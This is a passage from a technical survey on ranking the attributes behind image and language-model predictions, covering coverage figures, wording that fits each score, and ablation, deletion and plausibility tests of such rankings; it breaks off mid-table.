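A fixed top three produces the same sentence for both birds. To tell them apart, one can report the coverage, the listed attributes' share of all the positive scores:

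$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{list}} s_i}{\sum_i \max(s_i, 0)}.$$

The three attributes cover 2.0 of 2.5 points for bird A, or 80%, but only 2.0 of 20 points for bird B, or 10%. Dividing by the net total instead would give bird B a misleading 67%, because its negative scores cancel most of its positive ones. Coverage makes sense only for contributions, not for raw gradients.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, show the top five contributions and add a line for the sum of all the others. They also took four concept bottleneck models for CUB, kept only the five largest weights for each species, and counted how many predictions changed. In their own model, which they had trained to use about five attributes per species, 0.12% of predictions changed. In the other three, 49.21%, 81.40% and 98.34% changed. The highest figure is for the attribute search by Yan, Wang and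 colleagues, which connects every attribute to every species in its final layer. A list chosen separately for each photograph might do better than these fixed lists, but the wide range shows that a top-five list is hard to interpret without a coverage figure.

Training a model to use few attributes makes short lists more complete but does not make the attribute names accurate. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the attribute layer with random, untrained units on top of a ResNet18, the model still reached 68.91% accuracy on CUB with five units per species, compared with 75.79% for their trained attributes.

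The usual argument for a short list is psychological. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the five most important pieces of text because people tend to focus on a few causes of an event. It reports consistent findings with three and nine pieces, and relates these numbers to estimates of short-term memory capacity, which range from three to five items up to about seven. Memory limits restrict the length of a list but don't indicate how much of the score the listed attributes account for.

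Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured accuracy using only the top attributes, in a model that bases each class score on only a few attributes. Keeping the top three for each CUB photograph gave 72.59% accuracy, against 76.46% with all attributes kept. Keeping the top five also gave 76.46%, but five chosen at random from those with positive contributions gave 75.04%, so the ranking hardly mattered with five attributes.

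A sensible rule is to add attributes until coverage reaches a target, such as 80%, or until there are five. For bird B, the explanation would then need to include a note that its five attributes cover only a small part of the evidence.

### Negative scores and absent attributes

Scores measured from the average bird can be negative for two reasons, and positive for two reasons:

| | Attribute more present than average | Attribute less present than average |
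|---|---|---|
| Positive weight | Yellow throat counts for the class | Lack of a black mask counts against it |
| Negative weight | Wing bars count against the class | Lack of wing bars counts for it |

EAT's rule lists only the highest scores, so evidence against the class never appears. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) instead ranks contributions by absolute value and writes "NOT" before any attribute with a below-average activation. For a Red-headed Woodpecker, the top entry was a red head, and the lack of a rosy breast also raised the score. Readers also need the sign of each contribution, because "NOT" describes the bird and doesn't indicate whether the absence raised or lowered the score.

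*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same "NOT" label for probabilities. Five of the eight largest contributions for a Rose-breasted Grosbeak had this label, including "NOT solid belly pattern" and "NOT all-purpose bill shape". The label can mislead because it appears whenever the attribute's probability is below the training average. If the average for "black eye" is 0.9, a bird with a probability of 0.7 gets "NOT black eye" even though the model estimates that its eye is probably black. An accurate label would be "less evidence of a black eye than usual".

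Absent attributes can also crowd out present ones, because any bird lacks most of the attributes on the list. Srivastava and colleagues consider absences less informative than visible features. That seems right for "no hooked bill" on a sparrow, but "no wing bars" is useful if the runner-up species has them. One option is to list an absence only when its contrast score against a named rival species is large.

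### One property under several names

The grosbeak's list contains both "NOT solid breast pattern" and "multi-colored breast pattern". Both come from the same attribute group, so the second entry adds almost no new information. A simple fix is to allow one entry per group and give it the group's total score.

Duplicates can also come from different groups. One of EAT's top-three lists contains white upperparts, a white back and a grey bill, although the back is part of the upperparts. CUB puts back colour and upperparts colour in separate groups, so a limit of one attribute per group would not prevent this, and someone has to decide which groups overlap.

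Merging attributes can change their order. If white upperparts and a white back score 0.5 each and a grey bill scores 0.7, the bill comes first, but the merged entry "white back and upperparts" scores 1.0 and moves ahead of it. The program should therefore merge attributes before it picks the top few. It should decide which ones to merge by what their names mean, not by how often they occur together. For example, male Common Yellowthroats have both yellow throats and black masks, but these are separate reasons for the classification.

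### SANE: adding location and a prior

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, select an attribute with more than one kind of evidence. Their method, SANE (Salient Attributes for Network Explanation), explains why a model rates two images as similar, so there is no class. It gives each attribute of one image the score

$$e = \phi_1\, \hat{a} + \phi_2 \cos(m, n) + \phi_3\, t.$$

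Here $\hat a$ is a separate network's confidence that the image has the attribute. The map $m$ marks the regions that change the similarity score when covered, and $n$ marks where the separate network finds the attribute. Their cosine similarity is high when they match. The last term, $t$, is a TCAV score that measures how often the attribute raises the model's similarity scores. It is the same for every pair of images and acts as a prior on which attributes make good explanations. The researchers chose the three weights by trying values on held-out data.

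To test a selected attribute, they replaced the image with similar ones that lacked that attribute and measured the change in similarity. They used 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, one of fashion products and one of animals.

| Selection rule | Change in similarity, fashion | Change in similarity, animals |
|---|---|---|
| Random attribute | −6.3% | −8.5% |
| Prior alone | −8.5% | −22.0% |
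| Confidence and map match | −10.9% | −10.7% |
| All three terms | −11.8% | −24.1% |

The full rule did best on both datasets, but on animals the prior achieved nearly all of the effect without using the particular pair. A prior can favour attributes that usually matter over those that mattered this time. The map match avoids this problem but, like any heatmap, can't separate two attributes in the same place.

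Plummer and colleagues also asked 59 people to guess which of two images the model had rated as more similar to a third. People shown SANE's attribute were right 68.9% of the time on fashion and 61.3% on animals, compared with 66.0% and 42.0% without an explanation. On fashion, saliency maps alone lowered accuracy to 56.7%, though everyone who saw them called them helpful. With ten questions per person and 14 combinations of dataset and explanation type, each combination got only about 42 answers, so SANE's gain on fashion amounts to roughly one more correct answer. Both evaluations covered only the top attribute, so they don't show whether SANE's second and third choices belong in an explanation.

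### ReCBM: a compact set for a model

ReCBM is a concept bottleneck model that can infer uncertain attributes from related ones. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, use gradients to find a compact set of attributes that preserves its performance. They score attribute $i$ over $N$ validation images by

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\frac{\partial z_{n,y_n}}{\partial a_{n,i}}\right|\right)\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_{n,i}\right),$$

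where $z_{n,y_n}$ is the logit of image $n$'s correct class and $a_{n,i}$ is the attribute's probability after ReCBM has refined it. The number $r_{n,i}$ is close to 1 when ReCBM keeps its original estimate of the attribute and close to 0 when it relies on related attributes. An attribute scores high if the class depends on it and the other attributes can't replace it.

The program then searches for the smallest sufficient set of top-ranked attributes. It treats all other attributes as unknown, and ReCBM fills them in. A set is sufficient if the model predicts both attributes and classes at least as well as before on the validation images. Finally, the program tries to remove attributes from the set one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked.

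For CUB, the sufficient set had 99 of the 112 attributes. Accepting 90% of the original performance reduced it to 64. Such a list is useful to someone deciding which attributes people should check, but it is far too long to fit in a sentence.

Sets for individual species were much shorter, averaging 8.42 attributes, and the search succeeded for 166 of the 200 species. The search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever attribute most improves the weaker of the two kinds of performance, attribute or class, without using gradients. The set for the cardinal includes a blue forehead and yellow underparts, which cardinals lack. The absence of an attribute can help the classifier, so a blue forehead's inclusion in the set does not mean that the bird has one.

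Neither kind of set explains a single prediction. The global score averages over photographs, ignores signs, and uses the correct class even when the model predicted another. A set can also preserve overall accuracy while some individual predictions change. In the final test of the species sets, Sui and colleagues supplied the true values of the selected attributes and marked the rest as unknown. The sets reached 97.38% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on the species and on all others). If the true values were the usual species-level labels for CUB's 112 attributes, every photograph of a species gave the model identical input, so no detail of a particular photograph could have affected the result.

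Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sufficient sets of attributes for single images. A set qualifies if the prediction stays the same when the program erases every other attribute, and if no smaller part of the set is enough. To keep the search manageable, they assume that restoring an erased attribute never moves the model away from its original prediction. An image rarely has only one such set. For correctly classified cars, one version of the search found an average of 548 per image. Finding one set therefore justifies writing that its attributes were enough for the prediction, but not that they were *the* reasons for it.

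### A misclassified albatross

Xu and colleagues also use EAT's sentences to explain mistakes. EAT labelled one Sooty Albatross as a Black-footed Albatross and gave a solid tail, a grey wing and a hooked seabird bill as the reasons. It labelled another Sooty Albatross correctly, with white upperparts and a white back among its reasons. The researchers suggest that the network mislabelled the first bird because it relied on features that the two species share and missed the ones that separate them.

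That is a good hypothesis, but the lists aren't enough to establish it. If both species have the same tail, wing and bill, those attributes may have raised both class scores equally. A white back could have ranked fourth in the first photograph, or had a large negative score that EAT doesn't show. The error could also have come from the preliminary class score, which bypasses the attributes.

The white back is suspicious because Sooty Albatrosses have dark brown backs. The label or the photograph may be unusual, but EAT can also list an attribute that the bird lacks, in which case "This bird has a white back" would be false.

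*CE-FAM* (2025) gives stronger evidence for a similar mistake. A network labelled an indigo bunting as a goldfinch, and "yellow" made a large negative contribution to the score for "indigo bunting". Masking the yellow regions corrected the classification, so those regions evidently mattered, although masking removed their shape and texture as well as their colour. A list of the highest positive scores for "indigo bunting" would have omitted "yellow".

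### Wording that fits the score

The explanation "It is a Common Yellowthroat because it has a yellow throat" implies both that the bird has a yellow throat and that the throat produced the label. A raw gradient supports only a statement about sensitivity, such as "a small increase in the yellow-throat unit would have raised the class score more than the same increase in any other unit".

The table gives suitable wording for each score, mostly for the earlier bird with three attributes. The conductance example assumes that every attribute was zero for the black image.

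| Score | Wording |
|---|---|
| Raw gradient | "The class score was most sensitive to an increase in hooked bill." |
| Gradient length | "Some small change to the rounded-wing embedding would have affected the score most." |
| Gradient times activation | "Yellow throat made the largest estimated contribution, 1.8 points relative to zero." |
| Integrated gradients | "Of the 2.8-point difference from the baseline, the method assigned 1.8 to yellow throat." |
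| Conductance | "As the photograph faded in from black, 1.8 points of the change passed through yellow throat." |
| Ablation | "Setting yellow throat to zero lowered the class score by 1.8 points." |
| Contrast score | "Black mask contributed 0.8 of the 0.95-point lead over the runner-up." |

None of these sentences says that the label would have been different without the attribute, which would be false for this bird. The predicted class still leads by 0.15 points without the black mask, and its lead doesn't change without the yellow throat. "Without the black mask, the model would have chosen the other species" would be justified only if a test showed that removing the mask changes the prediction.

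If the runner-up is Wilson's Warbler, a fuller explanation could read: "The model predicted Common Yellowthroat over Wilson's Warbler. Yellow throat and black mask made up 93% of the positive contributions to the Common Yellowthroat score. Yellow throat added the same amount to both species' scores, and most of the lead came from black mask." This is longer than EAT's sentence, but it includes the coverage and the runner-up. If the model has a bypass, the explanation should also state how much of the score came from outside the attributes.

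## Testing a ranking by changing or removing attributes

If a ranking with "yellow throat" at the top is right, changing the yellow-throat unit should affect the class score more than changing other units. Researchers usually check this by setting some units to zero, running the rest of the network again and measuring how the output changes. These experiments test faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's output. Gradient-times-activation rankings mostly do well in them, but some of the tests are easy to pass.

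### Ablation, deletion and insertion

The simplest test ablates each attribute in turn and compares the actual effects with the scores. One can compute their correlation, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did, or count how often the score and the effect have the same sign. The flip rate, the share of images for which ablation changes the predicted class, is also useful because a drop in one logit doesn't change the label if the other logits drop just as much.

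A deletion test, like the earlier one on concept-graph nodes, removes attributes in ranked order without putting any back. If $z_k$ is the logit after the removal of $k$ of the $n$ attributes, the usual summary is the area under the curve,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{z_{k-1} + z_k}{2},$$

which is the curve's average height. A good ranking gives a small area. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores attributes in ranked order, so a good ranking gives a large area. For the three-attribute bird, with a baseline of zero, the results are:

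| Order of removal | Logit after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation (throat, mask, bill) | 2.8, 1.0, 0.2, 0 | 0.87 | 1.93 |
| Raw gradient (bill, throat, mask) | 2.8, 2.6, 0.8, 0 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Average over all orders | 2.8, 1.87, 0.93, 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The raw gradient does worse than a random order on both tests because it ranks the hooked bill first, and this bird barely has one. For this linear model, the areas from the two tests always add up to 2.8, so the second test gives no new information. The tests can disagree when one attribute can substitute for another. If either a yellow throat or a black mask is enough for a score of 1, deleting them one at a time gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, while inserting them one at a time gives 0, 1 and 1. Deletion shows how much must be removed before the prediction weakens, and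 insertion shows how little is needed to restore it.

Alshami and colleagues use both curves in CBM-Bench to test models, not rankings. They rank attributes without gradients, by the expected change in the correct class's logit when each attribute is masked. They then track the model's performance as they delete or restore attributes in that order. If performance falls quickly under deletion and recovers quickly under insertion, the predictions depend on a small set of attributes. They call this property output completeness. If performance falls slowly even when the most useful attributes are deleted first, a top-three explanation is unlikely to account for much of the prediction. The same order is also a demanding baseline for a gradient ranking because it comes from actual ablations, but it is an average over images and can miss what mattered in one photograph.

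### Planting a flaw in an outfit

Another approach is to make a known part of an input worse and check whether the ranking identifies that part. Tangseng and Okatani did this for IFIV, their gradient-times-activation score for the colours and outline drawings of clothes. They took the 1,000 test outfits that the network rated highest, which averaged 98.37 out of 100. For each item in each outfit, they made 500 altered versions by replacing one feature. A replacement outline came from another item of the same type, such as another pair of shoes, and replacement colours were random. They kept the ten versions that the network rated lowest. They also made a third set by replacing whole items.

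The 1,000 outfits contain 5,477 items, so each set has 54,770 flawed outfits. For each flawed outfit, the researchers computed every IFIV and picked the item and feature with the most negative value. For the outline and colour sets, a pick counted as correct only if both the item and the feature were right.

| Replaced part | Detected | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole item | 99.51% | 18.26% |
| Outline (shape and texture) | 98.99% | 9.13% |
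| Colours | 81.83% | 9.13% |

These are high detection rates, but keeping only the worst ten of 500 versions makes the test easier, because a feature that lowers the score a lot is easier to find than one that lowers it slightly. The network also scores the rest of each outfit as nearly perfect, so there are few other flaws to confuse with the planted one. Tangseng and Okatani attribute the lower figure for colours to smaller drops in the score, which suggests that detection would be worse for typical replacements. They had good reason to select versions, since a replacement that doesn't lower the score isn't a flaw, but they could have kept every version whose score fell by some minimum amount and reported detection separately for small and large drops.

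Shoes and accessories, which make up almost two thirds of the items, also raise the average for colours. Their detection rates were between 89% and 94%, compared with 57.95% for upper-body garments and 58.93% for outerwear. For the four types of main garment together, the rate works out at about 63%. A rate of 58% is nearly seven times the chance rate, but a user with a badly coloured shirt would get the wrong explanation about two times in five. Some of these errors may be debatable. If the researchers changed a shirt to green and it clashes with red trousers, the test accepts only the shirt as the answer, though the network's score may depend on both.

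The test compared IFIV only with random guessing, so the results show that IFIV finds large flaws, but not that it finds them better than a raw gradient or a plain ablation of each feature would.

### Deletion tests on image classifiers

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier whose logits are exact sums of contributions from sparse autoencoder latents. They inserted the autoencoder into the network, so the later layers receive only its reconstruction. Those layers have no constant terms and multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. Each contribution is an activation times a weight, as in gradient times activation, but the weight isn't quite the derivative because it changes with the input. For one school bus image, a latent for yellow supplied 4.3% of the logit.

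The researchers compared this ranking with two others, saliency and Sobol indices. Saliency uses the gradient alone. Sobol indices estimate how much of the variation in the logit each latent accounts for when many random groups of latents are masked. The test used eight ImageNet photographs from each of 50 classes. In both a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, deleting latents in order of contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy fastest, and the gap was widest in the earlier layers.

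Neither alternative was a strong competitor. Saliency ignores activation, so it can rank latents that are absent from the image first, like the hooked bill. The Sobol indices used an eighth of an earlier method's sampling because the autoencoders have at least 8,192 latents. Even the reduced version took over 32,000 runs per image. The comparison did not include gradient times activation, which is the obvious alternative to test against.

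Their test also exposed a problem with deletion curves. In an early layer, removing only a few latents made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of latents that contribute to every decision, which they suspect represent the average features of all images. Removing them harms the classification of any photograph, so a ranking can get an excellent deletion curve by putting them first, even though they explain nothing about the particular photograph. When the researchers exempted these latents from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed, but ranking by contribution still gave the steepest curves. Scoring each latent relative to its average activation would rank these latents lower if their activations vary little.

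Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing named attributes in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. Their method, EZPC, rates the image and each class name on 4,751 phrases such as "a red head", multiplies the two ratings for each phrase, and adds the products to get the class score. Each product is therefore the phrase's gradient-times-activation score and its exact contribution to the class score. On 5,000 images, removing the ten phrases with the largest products changed 16.9% of predictions, while removing ten random phrases changed 1.4%.

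The paper also reports that the class score falls further when the top phrases are removed than when random ones are, but this is guaranteed because the score is the sum of the products. The flip rate is more informative because it also depends on the scores of the rival classes. The comparison with random phrases is still uneven, because an average of about 490 phrases per image pass the paper's threshold for being active, so ten random phrases would include about one active phrase.

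The test's result may also depend on how it removes a phrase. The formula subtracts the products from one class's score, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the same phrases are also removed from the other classes' scores. In the bird example, the predicted class scores 2.8 and its rival 1.85, and yellow throat contributes 1.8 to each. If the test subtracts that contribution from the predicted class alone, the scores become 1.0 and 1.85, and the label flips. If it sets the throat unit to zero, the scores fall to 1.0 and 0.05, and the label stays the same. The first method therefore gives an attribute credit for evidence that the rival class shares.

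Removing the top phrase changed 5.9% of predictions, removing the top three changed 9.9%, and removing the top five changed 13.2%. The top phrases clearly matter more than random ones, but 83% of predictions stayed the same even when all ten were removed. The experiment also altered EZPC's sum, not the calculation inside CLIP, the network EZPC is meant to explain. The two agree on 92.92% of predictions for this dataset, so the result is only indirect evidence about CLIP.

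### Ablating latents in language models

Some of the most direct tests of gradient times activation come from language models. The earlier ten-latent result from Shu and colleagues is part of a longer series on Gemma 2 9B. They compared their method, GradSAE, which ranks latents by gradient times activation, with a ranking by activation alone, a much stronger baseline than a random order. The table shows how many of the model's correct answers stayed the same.

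| Latents turned off | Exact answers, ranked by activation | Exact answers, ranked by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.79% | 80.45% |
| 10 | 91.81% | 51.21% |
| 20 | 85.47% | 39.48% |
| 30 | 75.42% | 37.80% |
| Half as many as were active at the last token | 53.42% | 30.58% |

Turning off a single well-chosen latent spoiled about a fifth of the answers. Turning off latents from the bottom of either ranking left at least 98% of answers intact, so not every removal of this size breaks the model.

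In a second experiment, the researchers replaced a question's top latents with those from another question about the same passage, to see whether the model would answer the other question instead. With ten latents, it did so 7.99% of the time when they were chosen by gradient and 4.59% when they were chosen by activation. The gradient ranking was again better, but replacing ten latents rarely produced the intended answer, even though removing ten in the first experiment had ruined half the answers. An ablation can show that a prediction needs an attribute, but not that the attribute is enough to produce the prediction.

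In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen tested the approximation itself. They used four language models and tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. For each prompt, they multiplied the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability by a latent's activation to predict how setting that latent to zero would change the log-probability. They then set the latent to zero and measured the actual change. For comparison, they fitted a linear probe that predicts the answer's log-probability from the latent's activity at the last token, and used its slope to predict the same change.

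| Model | Gradient predicted the right sign | Probe predicted the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The gradient's record is impressive, particularly because the count leaves out ablations that had no effect. The probe's record looks worse than it should because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is active only earlier in the prompt.

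On one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the larger Gemma model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A method that ranks latents by how closely their activity is associated with the output put one latent first and another 23rd. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, even though it changed the model's activations four times as much as zeroing the 23rd did. Zeroing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results closely. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the difference but isn't additional evidence for it.

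Guo and colleagues also used steering to measure how accurate the first-order approximation remains as changes get larger. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations, so the corresponding score is the gradient along that direction, not multiplied by the latent's activation. For small steps, the predicted and actual effects were almost identical. When the step was on the scale of the latent's maximum observed activation, their signs still agreed for nearly all latents. At five times that size, most actual effects differed from predictions by more than half the predicted magnitude.

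A ranking depends on the order of the effects, which is harder to get right than their sign. At the maximum-activation scale, the gradient ranked the most influential latent first in 16 of 28 comparisons, far more often than the association method (3) or the probe (1). In the other 12, the latent it ranked first did not have the largest effect.

### Inactive attributes inflate agreement

Setting a unit to zero has no effect if it is already zero. Any score that multiplies by the activation is also zero for such a unit, so it matches the effect exactly. In a sparse layer, most units may be zero, and a test that includes them partly measures how well the score separates attributes that are present from those that are absent. That distinction is useful, but it can be made without a gradient.

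Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested how well SHAP scores match the effects of ablating features. SHAP divides a prediction among features by averaging over the possible orders of adding them. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score equals the gradient times the activation's difference from its average, so the results are directly relevant to gradient scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recognize positive film reviews from the sparse autoencoder latents of GPT-2. They compared SHAP scores for the individual sentence with scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. For 100 sentences, they ablated the latents ranked highest by either score and correlated the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the effects.

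| Classifier | Latents compared | Scores for the sentence | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural network | All candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Neural network | Active only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

When all candidates were included, the sentence's own scores did better for each of the 100 sentences. Among active latents, that advantage disappeared for the linear classifier and reversed for the neural network. The sentence's own scores had done well largely because they reflected which latents were active. They still did better at predicting whether an ablation would raise or lower the output, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09.

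These low correlations don't necessarily contradict the 91% to 97% that Guo and colleagues found, because the two studies tested scores differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed scores for their added classifiers but measured effects on GPT-2's own output, the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful". If the classifier and GPT-2 use different latents, a score can describe the classifier perfectly and still fail this test. Guo and colleagues took the gradient of the same output that they later measured. The two studies also treat baselines differently. SHAP compares a latent with its average activation, so an inactive latent can have a nonzero score even though the ablation, which sets latents to zero, doesn't change it. A fair test should use the same output and baseline as the score.

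Agreement between scoring methods does not replace such a test. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation (also measured from the average) had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another for the neural network, but none reliably predicted the direction of the effects on GPT-2.

The objection also applies to tests with a random baseline, such as those on CLIP phrases and concept-graph nodes. One remedy is to draw the random attributes only from the active ones. Another is to compare with a ranking by activation, as Shu and colleagues did.

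### Ablation can create unnatural activations

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete an attribute cleanly. Setting its value to zero may leave part of it in place or disturb other attributes. Second, deletion can produce activations unlike any that a real image would cause. If a tester sets "black mask" to zero on a male Common Yellowthroat, the unit for "black forehead" may stay at 0.9, a combination that may never have occurred in the head's training data. A highly nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so the drop in the logit may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of the mask. Kumar and Ahuja cite an experiment in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on features it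 should not have used.

How much unusual combinations of attributes affect the test depends on the head. In a linear head, removing the mask attribute lowers the logit by its weight times its activation, regardless of the other activations, so unusual combinations aren't a problem. It is still unclear what an activation of zero means, but the tester can repeat the ablation using the attribute's average value instead. If this changes the order of the effects, the baseline has to be stated in the explanation.

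For a nonlinear head, the replacement value should be realistic in context. Kumar and Ahuja describe the most accurate option, averaging the output over the values that the attribute takes when the other attributes have their current values. They consider this too computationally demanding in general, and it is for a layer with thousands of units. With 112 named attributes, it may be practical to approximate the average by finding photographs that are similar in the other attributes, copying the mask's value from each, and averaging the resulting outputs. Another option is to replace the whole image with a similar one that lacks the attribute, as Plummer and colleagues did. This guarantees natural activations but changes other things at the same time.

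Inserting a sparse autoencoder into a network changes the output even if no latent is ablated, because the autoencoder's reconstruction differs slightly from the original activations. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore compared each ablation with an unedited reconstruction. Guo and colleagues kept the reconstruction error in place, so that the edit changed only the latent's contribution to the activations.

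### Redundant attributes and missing evidence

Gradients and single ablations can both give zero for interchangeable attributes, such as the throat and mask above, so the two measures can agree and still be misleading. Ablating attributes in pairs reveals this case, and a layer with 112 attributes has only 6,216 pairs. Testing every larger group quickly becomes impractical, since the same layer has 227,920 groups of three. An insertion test can help because it shows a large gain as soon as any one of the interchangeable attributes is restored.

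Xie and Al-Moubayed found a related difference between adding and removing evidence. They added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences and checked whether the scores identified the latents whose activations had changed. SHAP ranked a changed latent above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. They then deleted the emotional word from sentences that had exactly one. The deletion moved GPT-2's output in the expected direction in 77% of cases, but SHAP did no better than chance at finding the latents responsible (52%).

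They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents, and warn against taking an ablation with no effect as proof that no latent carries the information. Another likely reason is that deleting the word deactivates a latent, and scores based on activation give little weight to inactive latents. Setting the wing-bar unit to zero similarly misses its effect for species without wing bars, but raising it to the value it has for birds with wing bars would reveal the effect.

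### Metrics that ignore the ranking

Kumar and Ahuja prefer to test an explanation by using it to reconstruct the model's output. They found a basic fault in earlier measures of this kind by trying them on explanations of known quality. They took a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes and built a perfect explanation of its last layer from the layer's own weights. Each class got one concept, with the same direction as the class's weight vector and an importance equal to the vector's length. They made a second explanation by replacing the importances with random numbers, and a third by also randomizing the directions. A sound measure should give the first explanation a perfect score and the other two worse scores.

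They compared three measures. The measure from a method called ICE rebuilds the layer's activations from the concepts and passes them through the network's final layer. ConceptSHAP's measure does the same with a small trained network in between. Their own measure, SURF, needs no training. It multiplies the amount of each concept in the image by its importance for the class and adds up the results. The table shows how much probability each reconstruction assigns to different classes than the model does, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$, where $p_i$ is the model's probability for class $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the reconstructed one.

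| Explanation | ICE | ConceptSHAP | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Random importances | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so it gives a perfect score to an explanation whose importances are random. It therefore cannot test a ranking, which is the order of the importances. ConceptSHAP's measure doesn't use them either, and it gives the fully random explanation the best score of the three explanations.

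A second fault is to check only the predicted class. With random importances, SURF's reconstruction still picked the same class as the network 97.5% of the time but misplaced 86% of the probability. In a comparison of seven real methods, MCD also matched the network's choice 99.4% of the time but misplaced 43% of the probability. A sparse autoencoder did best, misplacing about 20%, and Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful.

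The experiment with random explanations did not include deletion tests, so the case against those tests rests on argument alone. A deletion test would at least detect random importances, since it removes attributes in order of importance. SURF also has a narrower range, because it applies only to the last layer, where the true relationship between activations and logits is linear.

An attribute layer with a linear head meets that condition. The full set of contributions then reproduces every logit, so SURF is more informative when applied to the few attributes that a sentence lists. The three-attribute bird and its one rival have logits of 2.8 and 1.85, which give the predicted class a probability of 72%. Yellow throat alone gives logits of 1.8 and 1.8, or a probability of 50%, so 22% of the probability is misplaced. Black mask alone gives logits of 0.8 and 0, or 69%, so 3% is misplaced.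 The throat does better on SURF's other metric, the average error in the logits, with 0.53 against 1.93 for the mask. The two metrics therefore rank these attributes differently, as single-class and contrast scores did.

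## Comparing a ranking with the reasons people give

A birdwatcher who reads "because it has a yellow throat" beside a photograph of a Common Yellowthroat will probably accept the explanation, even if the throat had no effect on the class score. Such an explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people or matches the reasons they would give. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness and note that an explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce convincing reasons unrelated to the decision. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in court, where a judge could mistake it for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending.

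Ablation tests compare a ranking with the model's behaviour, while plausibility tests compare it with people's reasons. If a ranking differs from an expert's reasons, it may describe the model wrongly, or it may correctly describe a model that weighs the attributes differently from the expert.

### Expert reasons for 18,108 outfits

Zou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Reasons for Outfit Evaluation with Gradient Penalty*, compared gradient rankings with expert reasons. They collected 18,108 outfits that internet users had put together, each with a top and a bottom. Nine annotators who had majored in fashion judged the outfits good, normal or bad. An outfit was bad if anything about it clashed, normal if nothing did, and good if it also had something special. For good and bad outfits, the annotators also named colour, print or design as the decisive reason, with "design" covering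 material, silhouette and details such as ruffles. They settled each label by vote. About 75% of the outfits were normal, 16% good and 9% bad.

The network computes separate features for colour, print, material, silhouette and details. For each of these, a small network combines the features of the top and the bottom into a group of units. The five groups form the attribute layer, and another small network computes the logits for "good", "normal" and "bad" from this layer alone. Information about one attribute can still leak into the features for another. The print features, for instance, come from an image network that also receives the garment's colours.

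Zou and colleagues score factor $r$ for judgment $j$ by

$$\mathrm{contrib}^+_j(r) = \frac{1}{|I_r|}\sum_{i \in I_r} \max\left(0, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\right)\max(0, x_i),$$

where $y_j$ is the judgment's logit, $x_i$ is the value of unit $i$, and $I_r$ is the set of units that belong to the factor. This is gradient times activation, except that it drops negative evidence and averages over the units instead of adding them up.

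To explain why an outfit is good, they subtract the score for "normal" and pick the factor with the largest difference:

$$r_{\text{good}} = \arg\max_r \left(\mathrm{contrib}^+_{\text{good}}(r) - \mathrm{contrib}^+_{\text{normal}}(r)\right).$$

For a bad outfit, the formula uses "bad" in place of "good", and normal outfits get no reason. Zou and colleagues argue that people want to know what makes an outfit better or worse than an ordinary one, not everything that contributed to its score. The subtraction resembles a contrast score but can give a different result, because the formula sets negative derivatives to zero before subtracting. Suppose a unit with value 1 raises the "good" logit by 1 and lowers the "normal" logit by 2. It increases the lead of "good" over "normal" by 3, but its score is 1 − 0 = 1.

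### How often the rankings matched the experts

The table gives averages on 3,000 test outfits over five training runs. Reason accuracy covers only good and bad outfits that the network judged correctly. IFIV is Tangseng and Okatani's gradient-times-activation score, which Zou and colleagues applied to their own network.

| Method | Learned from expert reasons | Judgment accuracy | Reason accuracy |
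|---|---|---|---|
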